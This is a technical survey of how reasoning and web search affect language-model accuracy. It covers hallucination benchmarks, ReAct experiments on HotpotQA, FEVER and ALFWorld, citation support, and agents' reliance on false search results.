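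*HalluWorld* (2026) compares the same models with reasoning on and off, using questions about small worlds whose true state the testers know. Reasoning lowered the error rate on facts the model could read directly from the description, from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it raised the error rate on questions about cause and effect, from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus and from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet. The proposed explanation is that these questions require the model to simulate what happens next, and a longer simulation leaves more room for invented events. Reasoning made almost no difference on questions designed to test uncertainty.

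In maths, each step has a right answer that later steps can confirm or contradict, but a simulated event may have nothing to check it against. Separately, reasoning can fail when a familiar puzzle has altered details.

### Recalling facts the model has stored

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that reasoning often helps even with questions that need no calculation, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. They tested 13 models with and without reasoning on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking ten questions about each fact and collecting eight responses to each question.

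The experiment separates storing a fact from being able to recall it. To test storage, Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact. If the model could usually complete the passage or answer a question about the missing part, they counted the fact as stored. For a fact to count as known, the model had to answer four questions correctly more often than not, without the passage. The questions used two wordings and asked about the fact in both directions, for example where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

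GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning reduced the failures to 11% or 12%. Across the models with built-in reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

Reasoning helped most on questions the models answered least accurately without it. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on the reversed questions and 12 on the others.

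Reasoning most likely helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored, perhaps because writing about related people and places creates a context closer to the one in which it learned them. The facts tested needed no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues also ruled out that reasoning models improved mainly because their responses became more varied and a correct one turned up by luck, since those models' responses to a given question became more consistently correct.

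This seems to conflict with the small gains that Sprague and colleagues found on knowledge questions. The question format may explain part of the difference. Many of their datasets were multiple-choice, and Calderon and colleagues found that models had no particular trouble with reversed questions when the right answer was among the options. A model can recognise an answer without first retrieving it. The models also differed, and the largest gains in recall came from those trained to reason.

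Reasoning can improve accuracy overall while making answers to some questions worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares answers to each question with reasoning on and off, and calls it "thinking-induced hallucination" when a model is right without reasoning and wrong with it. When a model is unsure of a fact, it can bring in a similar name or build on a false association as it writes more text.

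Calderon and colleagues excluded questions that a model didn't attempt from their scores. These were rare because the prompts asked only for a short answer. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning helps a model find facts, but it doesn't show whether reasoning makes the model more willing to admit that it doesn't know.

### Guessing at facts the model lacks

Models guess partly because of how developers train and test them. *Why language models hallucinate* shows that the usual training objectives would lead to some false statements even if the training text contained no errors. Many tests also give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed a test for Artificial Analysis that measures how often models guess and penalises wrong answers but not refusals.

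The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate", is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer:

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30 has a guessing rate of 25%, which is the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals (10/40). If reasoning turns some refusals into correct answers and leaves the number of wrong answers unchanged, the guessing rate goes up even though the model has become more useful.

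Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from early 2026 cover many models at more than one setting. The table shows four of them, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 41% | 75% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 46% | 60% | 32% |
| GLM-4.6 | Off | 21% | 66% | 52% |
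| GLM-4.6 | On | 27% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 47% | 85% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 29% | 61% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 38% | 61% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 44% | 80% | 45% |

More reasoning brought more correct answers in all four models, but its effect on guessing varied. Claude Opus 4.5 guessed less, while Z.ai's open model GLM-4.6 almost stopped declining questions. Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers overall, but its guessing rate rose. GPT-5.2 attempted about 13% more of the questions at extra-high effort than at medium, and got roughly half of those extra answers wrong. The guessing rate doesn't always move in one direction as effort increases. GPT-5 guessed at rates of 86%, 76%, 80% and 82% on its minimal, low, medium and high settings.

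Results from autumn 2026 are just as mixed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a guessing rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77% at high effort to 79% at max. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, rose from 64 to 67, so it answered about 12% or 13% of all questions wrong at both settings.

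The choice of model can matter far more than the effort level. In September 2026, with both models at max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had a guess rate of 92% and GPT-6 Astra had one of 51%. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The newer Astra doesn't necessarily guess more, because in October Artificial Analysis had removed the test questions that had become too easy.

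Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so these rates provide little evidence about questions that nobody could answer, such as those with a false premise. When a model lacks a fact, raising the effort setting does not replace testing that particular model at the setting it will run on, or letting it look the fact up.

### Choosing by task

The table covers a model that answers questions itself, without tools, and not one that judges another model's answers.

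| Task | Expected effect of reasoning first | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and algorithms | Large gain, though running code usually does better | Strong, mostly from prompted models up to 2024 |
| Formal logic | Moderate gain | Strong, from the same models |
| Hard science questions, multiple choice | Higher average accuracy, sometimes with less consistent answers | Moderate: eight models on one test set |
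| Commonsense and reading comprehension | Little or no gain | Strong for prompted models, weaker for current reasoning models |
| Recalling an obscure fact | Clear gain if the model has stored the fact | Moderate: 13 models, all on Wikipedia facts |
| A fact the model lacks | Guessing may rise or fall, depending on the model | Strong that the effect varies, weak for predicting a new model |
| Picking up hidden rules from examples | Possible large loss | Moderate: few tasks, and the largest gap compares two models |
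| Predicting what happens next in a described world | Possible small loss | Limited: two related models on one benchmark |

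## Letting the model look things up as it reasons: ReAct on factual questions

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves a model to rely on the facts it retained from training, while ReAct lets it look facts up as it reasons.

Yao and colleagues start from an agent, here a model that works on a task by choosing actions from a set *A* and reading the results, called observations. They enlarge the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* contains every possible piece of text, and call a choice from *L* a thought. The model then draws its answer from P(*a* | *q*, *r*, *o*), where *r* stands for its thoughts and *o* for the observations.

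They also tried ReAct on household and shopping tasks, but for factual questions *A* held three actions:

- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name or, if there is no such page, the names of five similar ones.
- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- finish[answer] ends the run.

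This was a much weaker search tool than others available in 2022. Yao and colleagues chose it so that the model would have to work out in writing what to look for.

The prompt contained human-written exemplars, six for one set of questions and three for the other, and adding more did not help. PaLM-540B continued in the same format, and the run stopped after seven steps on the first set and five on the second, because longer runs did not improve the results. The table paraphrases one of the exemplars, which asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into.

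| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find where the eastern sector extends, then find that area's elevation. | search[Colorado orogeny] | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector. | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains. | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions. |
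| 4 | The one in the United States is needed. | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| 5 | That is the range. | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | None |

The third search depends on the result of the second step, because the question doesn't mention the High Plains. The fourth corrects a search that turned out to be ambiguous.

### Results on two sets of questions

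HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. FEVER contains claims, which the model has to classify as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to judge because it doesn't give enough information. The model received only the question or claim, without any passages. Yao and colleagues made the prompts for the simpler methods by deleting the thoughts, the actions and observations, or all three from the ReAct exemplars.

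| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Self-consistency (vote of 21 chains) | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct first, then the vote | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote first, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |

Reasoning alone did not help with fact-checking. A false claim in FEVER may differ from the truth in a single detail, and a chain of thought can repeat that detail. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model split the claim into two parts, wrote that both were true, and answered that Wikipedia supported the claim. With ReAct, it searched for the film, noted that the page gave the year as 2007, and answered that Wikipedia refuted the claim. With actions but no thoughts, it retrieved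 the same page but still gave the wrong answer.

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points lower than chain-of-thought prompting, a gap too small to mean much. *ReAct Prompting*, the code page for the experiments, lists PaLM with ReAct at 29.4% on HotpotQA and 62.2% on FEVER, using random samples of 500 questions, so a different sample was enough to close the gap. The same page lists a version of GPT-3 at 30.4% and 54%, which suggests that the gain on FEVER depends on the model. Systems that other researchers trained specifically for these tasks scored far higher than any of the prompts, at 67.5% and 89.5%, but according to Yao and colleagues they needed about 140,000 and 90,000 training examples.

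### Switching between memory and search

The best results came from combining ReAct with self-consistency, using one of two rules:

- Run ReAct first. If it gives no answer within the step limit, fall back on the vote.
- Take the vote first. If the most common answer gets fewer than half of the votes, run ReAct.

The first rule did best on HotpotQA (35.1%) and the second on FEVER (64.6%). Both rules needed only three to five chains to match a plain vote among 21. The second rule treats disagreement among the chains as a sign that the model hasn't learned the fact, so it doesn't trigger a search when most of the chains share an error.

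Yao and colleagues also trained two smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer. ReAct had been the worst of the four basic methods for these models on HotpotQA, probably because they could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples in the prompt, but after training it was the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. Training on direct answers or chains of thought worked much less well, probably because it teaches a model particular facts, some of them false, rather than how to find facts, as training on ReAct runs does.

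### What the errors were

To see why ReAct had not beaten chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method and labelled the problems. They counted an answer as hallucinated if its facts or reasoning were made up. Among wrong answers, 56% from chain-of-thought prompting were hallucinated and none from ReAct were. Among right answers, the figures were 14% and 6% respectively.

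The 56% is the share of chain-of-thought's wrong answers that were hallucinated, not of all its answers. An overall rate also depends on how often each method was right. For chain-of-thought prompting, it is 0.706 × 56% + 0.294 × 14%, or about 44%. The last two columns of the table apply this calculation to every type of problem. They are rough estimates that Yao and colleagues did not make.

| Problem | Wrong answers, chain-of-thought | Wrong answers, ReAct | All answers, chain-of-thought (estimate) | All answers, ReAct (estimate) |
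|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 56% | 0% | 44% | 2% |
| Reasoning error | 16% | 47% | 11% | 34% |
| Search found nothing useful | – | 23% | – | 17% |
| Right, but worded differently from the reference | 28% | 29% | 20% | 21% |

Excluding the wording mismatches, about 51% of all answers were wrong with either method. Searching nearly eliminated invented facts, but other errors took their place. In many of ReAct's reasoning errors, the model kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions. In one failed search, the model looked for "goddess frigg", which doesn't exist, instead of the page it needed, "Frigg".

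Such failures are at least visible in the transcript, unlike an invented date. But the model can also retrieve a real page about the wrong subject. When asked which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*, the model found pages about a district of Venice and a 2013 film, compared those, and happened to get the right answer.

With only 50 wrong answers, the 56% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, and finding no hallucinations among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. ReAct's odd-numbered percentages also can't come from exactly 50 answers, so the number labelled may have been slightly different. These problems are too small to explain the drop in hallucination, but they leave the exact sizes of the other categories uncertain.

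### How models search now

Developers no longer need exemplars to get a model to search. They list a search tool in their request, and the model decides when to use it. To search, the model writes a structured tool call with a query, and the software runs it and returns the results. The cycle is still the one ReAct used. *SmartSearch* (2026), for example, defines its search agent by ReAct's sequence of thought, action and observation. But agents now have more tools. The agent in *Harness-1* (2026) has eight and can take up to 40 turns. It can send five queries at once, read whole documents, and check a claim against documents it has already found.

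The training has changed too. As *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) recounts, earlier methods often depended on good demonstrations, which are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning only needs questions and a way to score the final answers. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe one such method:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason each time it receives new information, and says that it may search as often as it likes.
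2. When the model finishes writing a query between two markers, the software pauses it, runs the search and inserts the passages it finds.
3. The model continues until it gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
4. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 if it doesn't. The reasoning and the queries earn nothing by themselves.

Training maximises E[reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the model being trained, π₀ is a reference copy of it, KL measures how much π differs from π₀, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The update skips every token that came from the search engine, because the model didn't write those tokens and learning to produce them could make training unstable.

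On seven sets of factual questions, this method improved on various ways of using retrieved text by an average of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter one. These are relative gains, so a 41% gain would mean going from 30% correct to about 42%. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a run like the one about the two board games would get the same reward as one that found the right pages. The method therefore trains careful reading only to the extent that it leads to correct answers.

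### Accuracy with and without search

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four commercial models, with and without their built-in search, on 783 questions about facts from before their training ended. It also tested them, only with search, on 288 questions whose answers had changed since then, such as who currently holds an office. The models could search at most twice per question.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search | Newer facts, search |
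|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |

Search helped all four models with facts they could have learned in training, and it helped the smaller models most. The newer facts were harder, although they were widely reported and a simple search should have found them. When Kale instead gave the models a summary of the top two Google results, they got 85% to 91% of the newer questions right.

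Part of the problem was that the models didn't search on 6% to 12% of the newer questions, and they got all of those wrong. Kale also examined failures after a search. In three of the models, 39% to 45% of these failures came from a poor query, 40% to 48% from outdated or inadequate sources, and only 11% to 16% from failing to use the right information when the model had it. Some of the paper's detailed breakdowns don't agree with its main results, so small differences between models should carry little weight.

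Searching the web helps less consistently on everyday questions. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. When a model chose to search, they ran the prompt again with search turned off and had another model rate the factual accuracy of both answers on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Accuracy rating without search | Accuracy rating with search |
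|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

The ratings rose for three models and fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most often. A model did the rating, and its scores came within one point of a person's only 67% to 77% of the time, so the small drop for Claude is weak evidence of harm. The gains of half a point or more are harder to dismiss.

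The closest modern counterpart to the FEVER result comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to rate political claims on the fact-checking site PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives all six ratings equal weight. Models without reasoning or search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did at most slightly better, with an average gain of 0.06, and one did worse. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but the Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

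Much of the gain may have come from finding PolitiFact's verdict. The GPT models linked to the site's article on the claim in about 45% of their answers. Scores were highest, around 0.90, when DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and every summary included the verdict. The experiment shows that models can find and use an existing fact-check, but it is weak evidence of how well they judge claims that nobody has checked yet.

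Search can also help a model find errors in other text. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), search results helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct false statements. The weaker models gained the most, but even with search they could still do worse than the best models without it.

### When the retrieved text is false

A model that relies on what it finds will also repeat false information. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often this happens. They let 14 models search the web to answer 418 factual questions, but rewrote the search results to include a false answer. When the false answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models repeated it 68.0% of the time. The rate was 36.9% for made-up names and unlikely numbers, and 12.6% for unrelated answers, such as "11"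 as the name of the chancellor.

Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible, since the world may have changed. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions a model had answered correctly without searching in at least two of three attempts. When shown plausible false results, models gave up the right answer 56.4% of the time. This happened even with facts that can't change. All 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to a monkey called Albert II. On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave up 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

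Reasoning reduced the problem but didn't solve it. In two sizes of the open model Qwen3, the versions that reason gave up 44% and 39% of their correct answers, compared with 66% and 75% for the versions that don't. When these reasoning models repeated the false answer, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of runs and had contained the right answer in 18% and 28%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false information from a search or a code tool warned the user, so a person who sees only the final answer would usually have no sign that it was wrong.

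Instructions helped a little. Six of the models repeated plausible false answers 75.4% of the time, and 70.0% when told to check conflicting results with more searches. Their accuracy with genuine results stayed at 94.2%. Telling them to compare results with what they already knew reduced the repetition rate further, to 67.6%, but their accuracy with genuine results fell to 90.9%.

These rates describe a bad case, because Yang and colleagues chose one false answer per question and put it into the search results, so another search was unlikely to expose it. A real search often returns some correct pages. The experiment shows what a model does when its sources give the same false answer, but not how often that happens on the open web.

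### When a citation does not support the claim

Models that search usually cite pages, which lets a reader check their claims. But *ReportBench* (2025) found that reports by research agents sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim.

Chatbots now rarely cite invented pages. Amani and colleagues found that such pages accounted for 1% to 2% of the citations in answers from four chatbots, but that claims without proper support were far more common. They broke each answer into individual claims and looked for text that supported them. The citation right after a claim supported it for 30% to 46% of all claims. Many other claims had support on a different page that the answer cited, or on a page that the model had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of these pages. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims were also rated less accurate, at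 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

Other measurements give much better results because they are narrower. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which between 78% and 94% of citations supported their claims. That benchmark counts only claims that come with a citation, whereas Amani and colleagues counted every claim in the answer. A model can therefore score well on the benchmark by citing sources accurately for only a few claims.

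Long reports add another source of error, because several models handle the information before it reaches the reader. In a typical system, one model summarises search results, a second writes notes from the summaries, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three such systems, comparing each model's output with the text it had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if that text didn't support it or if it lacked necessary citations.

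Models that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, compared with 47% to 71% for those that wrote notes from several sources. In the AI-Q system, 85% of the errors in the final reports arose when the orchestrator put the report together. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements its sources didn't support, and the rest were problems with citations, so many of the flawed sentences may still have been true. A model labelled the sentences and agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50, so these rates are approximate.

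Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original excerpts instead of another model's notes. These changes added about five percentage points to the share of claims supported by their citations, without making the reports worse in other ways.

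## Using ReAct for multi-step tasks, and what its written thoughts contribute

On factual questions, ReAct's searches gave the model facts it lacked, most clearly in fact-checking. A model can complete a household or shopping task through actions alone, so comparing runs with and without thoughts on these tasks gives a better idea of what the thoughts add. Yao and colleagues made this comparison in two simulated environments.

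ALFWorld is a text game set in a house. The model receives a task, such as putting a clean soap bar on the countertop, and types commands like "go to cabinet 2" or "open fridge 1". After each command, the game describes what the model can now see. A house can have more than 50 places to look, and the model learns what is in each one only by going there. The tasks include moving one or two objects, cleaning, heating or cooling an object before moving it, and examining an object under a lamp. The usual test has 134 games.

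WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The model might have to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. It searches, opens product pages, chooses options and buys a product, and it succeeds only if the purchase meets every requirement.

Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B exemplars of the same type of task, with occasional thoughts to break down the goal, note what had been done, or guess where an object might be. They compared this with using the same exemplars without the thoughts. Adding thoughts raised the success rate from 45% to 71% on ALFWorld and from 30.1% to 40.0% on WebShop. Human experts reached 59.6% on WebShop.

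Both ALFWorld figures come from the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57%, so 71% overstates what a typical prompt would achieve. But even the worst ReAct prompt scored 48%, higher than the best prompt without thoughts.

The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter. When Yao and colleagues limited them to the current goal and subgoal, the best prompt scored 53%. These thoughts left out when a subgoal was finished, what came next, and where an object was likely to be. In one failed run, a person deleted an invented statement from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then completed the task.

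### Moving and replacing the thoughts

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, repeated the experiment with newer models and altered the exemplars in several ways:

- **Thoughts first:** one long thought at the start replaces the thoughts between actions.
- **Placebo:** every thought becomes "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step."
- **Reordered:** the sentences within each thought appear in reverse order.
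- **Failed actions:** the exemplar includes two commands that don't work, along with the game's reply, "Nothing happens."

The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Actions only | ReAct | Thoughts first | Placebo | Reordered | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 47.0 |
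| GPT-4-0314 | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped all four OpenAI models, by 11 to 20 points. Claude Opus lost about 7 points, or four tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. These results are evidence against spreading thoughts between actions, but not against reasoning, since the model still writes a plan before it acts. ALFWorld also suits a plan made in advance, because the house changes only when the model does something. In the earlier question about the Colorado orogeny, by contrast, the model couldn't have planned to look up the High Plains before a search mentioned them.

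GPT-4-0613's results are the strongest evidence against the thoughts themselves. It completed 70.0% of tasks with actions only, 26.7% with ReAct, and still only 40.0% with the thoughts put first.

The placebo results are more mixed than Bhambri and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that performance is "minimally influenced" by what the thoughts contain. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about the same with the placebo as with ReAct, and both versions of GPT-4 scored higher. But the placebo lowered GPT-3.5-Instruct's score by almost 10 points and Claude Opus's from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 tasks to 18. These were also the only two models that the thoughts had seemed to help, since no others did better with ReAct than with actions only.

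Two further versions support the same conclusion. All five models did worse when the opening thought said "the object" and "the desired location" instead of naming them. They also did worse when a thought explained why each failed command hadn't worked than when they saw the failed commands alone. The sample prompt for the version with only failed commands contains no thoughts, so its high scores may come partly from leaving them out.

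### Changing the exemplars

Bhambri and colleagues then kept ReAct's format but changed the examples the model saw. Normally, both examples show the same type of task the model has to do.

| Model | ReAct | One exemplar from another task | Both from another task | One exemplar of each task type | Shortest solutions | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 32.0 | 20.1 | 1.6 |
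| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 | Prompt too long | 39.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 50.0 |

When both exemplars came from another type of task, every model fell below 7%, even though the tasks share most of their commands. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the exemplars moved one object and the task required moving two. One matching exemplar, or a set of six covering every type of task, was often enough to prevent the drop. The prompt should therefore include an example of each type of task the model will be given.

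The collapse doesn't show that the thoughts were useless, because Bhambri and colleagues report no actions-only result with mismatched exemplars, and the actions-only prompt might have collapsed too. With the thoughts placed first, GPT-3.5-Turbo still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both exemplars came from another task.

The synonym results are unreliable because of a mistake in the prompt. The replacement was meant to change words like "fridge" to "refrigerator" in the exemplars, but it apparently also changed the "pen" in "open" to "ballpointpen", so the sample prompt contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". The low scores may reflect this nonsense command more than any sensitivity to synonyms.

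### Limits of the experiment

The GPT-4 and Claude results come from only 60 ALFWorld tasks, so a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%. The paper gives 40% to 60%, which would be right for 100 tasks. The large differences, such as GPT-4-0613's 43-point drop with ReAct, are well beyond chance, but many of the smaller ones are not.

Some scores also depended on whether the game could parse the model's output. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it added explanations to its commands. The Claude models also scored zero until Bhambri and colleagues told them to write only the action. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. Formatting problems might therefore explain part of GPT-4-0613's poor result with ReAct, though Bhambri and colleagues didn't test this.

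The WebShop results add little, because scores were so low that changing the thoughts could hardly make a visible difference. No model scored above about 8% with any of the prompts, compared with PaLM's 40% in the original experiment. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that this is because their randomly chosen requests resembled the exemplar less than the original ones did. GPT-4-0613 scored 8% with actions only and 4% with ReAct, but on 50 requests that is four successes against two.

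### A similar result in planning

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found a similar dependence on examples in Blocksworld, a planning problem about rearranging blocks. It comes from the same group at Arizona State University and covers models of the same generation, so it is not fully independent support. In the simplest version of the problem, all the blocks start unstacked and the model has to build one stack in a given order. The table shows the percentage of 261 such problems that each model solved.

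| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Solved stacking problems, no reasoning | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Worked reasoning for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Worked reasoning for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Worked reasoning for stacking from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

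In tests by Stechly and colleagues, reasoning that applies to any Blocksworld problem did nearly as well as the most specific reasoning for the two OpenAI models, and better for Claude. This weakens their conclusion that only the most specific reasoning comes close to the largest gain. The stronger evidence is that accuracy fell quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the examples, even though the procedure was the same. Ordinary planning software solved every problem.

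Small errors accumulating over many steps could cause such a decline. To test this, Stechly and colleagues used long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. The models got all 118 possible one-step calculations right, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. This suggests that it did not follow the demonstrated procedure reliably, although a model could also make more calculation errors within a long expression than on a single step. A simpler procedure carried over much better to longer problems. In this task, the models tracked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. The examples covered only a few steps, but accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 30 steps.

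### Thoughts that keep track of the goal

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models without built-in reasoning on all 134 ALFWorld tasks, and the results favour thoughts more clearly. The paper's own method, also called ReflAct, prompts the model to describe its current state in relation to the goal before each action, instead of thinking about what to do next.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
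|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

ReAct scored higher than acting without thoughts in all four models, and a different kind of thought scored higher still. GPT-4o's scores also show that it could do the tasks, even though it scored zero in the earlier experiment.

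Kim and colleagues also measured how thoughts affect the choice of action, using entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible action. In Llama 3.1 8B, average entropy fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with ReAct. Assuming natural logarithms, this is equivalent to choosing among 1.3 equally likely actions instead of 3.4. The model concentrates probability on fewer actions, but the action it chooses can be wrong if the thought is wrong. In one run, the model put a soap bottle back in a cabinet, then decided to look for the soap bar in the same cabinet, where it had already looked. Both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B failed some tasks with ReAct that they completed without thoughts.

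### Thinking between actions in trained agents

The finding about exemplars matters less for current agents, because developers now train models to use tools and usually give them instructions instead of exemplars. The broader claim that thoughts contribute little doesn't hold for these agents in general, although they can often do without some of their thoughts.

The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) tested its M2 model with its reasoning from previous turns either kept or deleted. In both conditions, the model still reasoned before each action.

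| Test | Earlier thoughts kept | Earlier thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

Deleting the thoughts lowered every score, with large drops in customer service and web search. These are the developer's own results for a model designed to keep its thoughts, so part of the loss may come from giving it unfamiliar input, and another model might lose less.

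An agent can also think too little before it acts. In March 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which only gave the model a place to write between other tool calls. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an earlier customer-service test, success rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, but the prompt also included examples of useful reasoning, which may account for some of the gain. On the retail tasks, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%.

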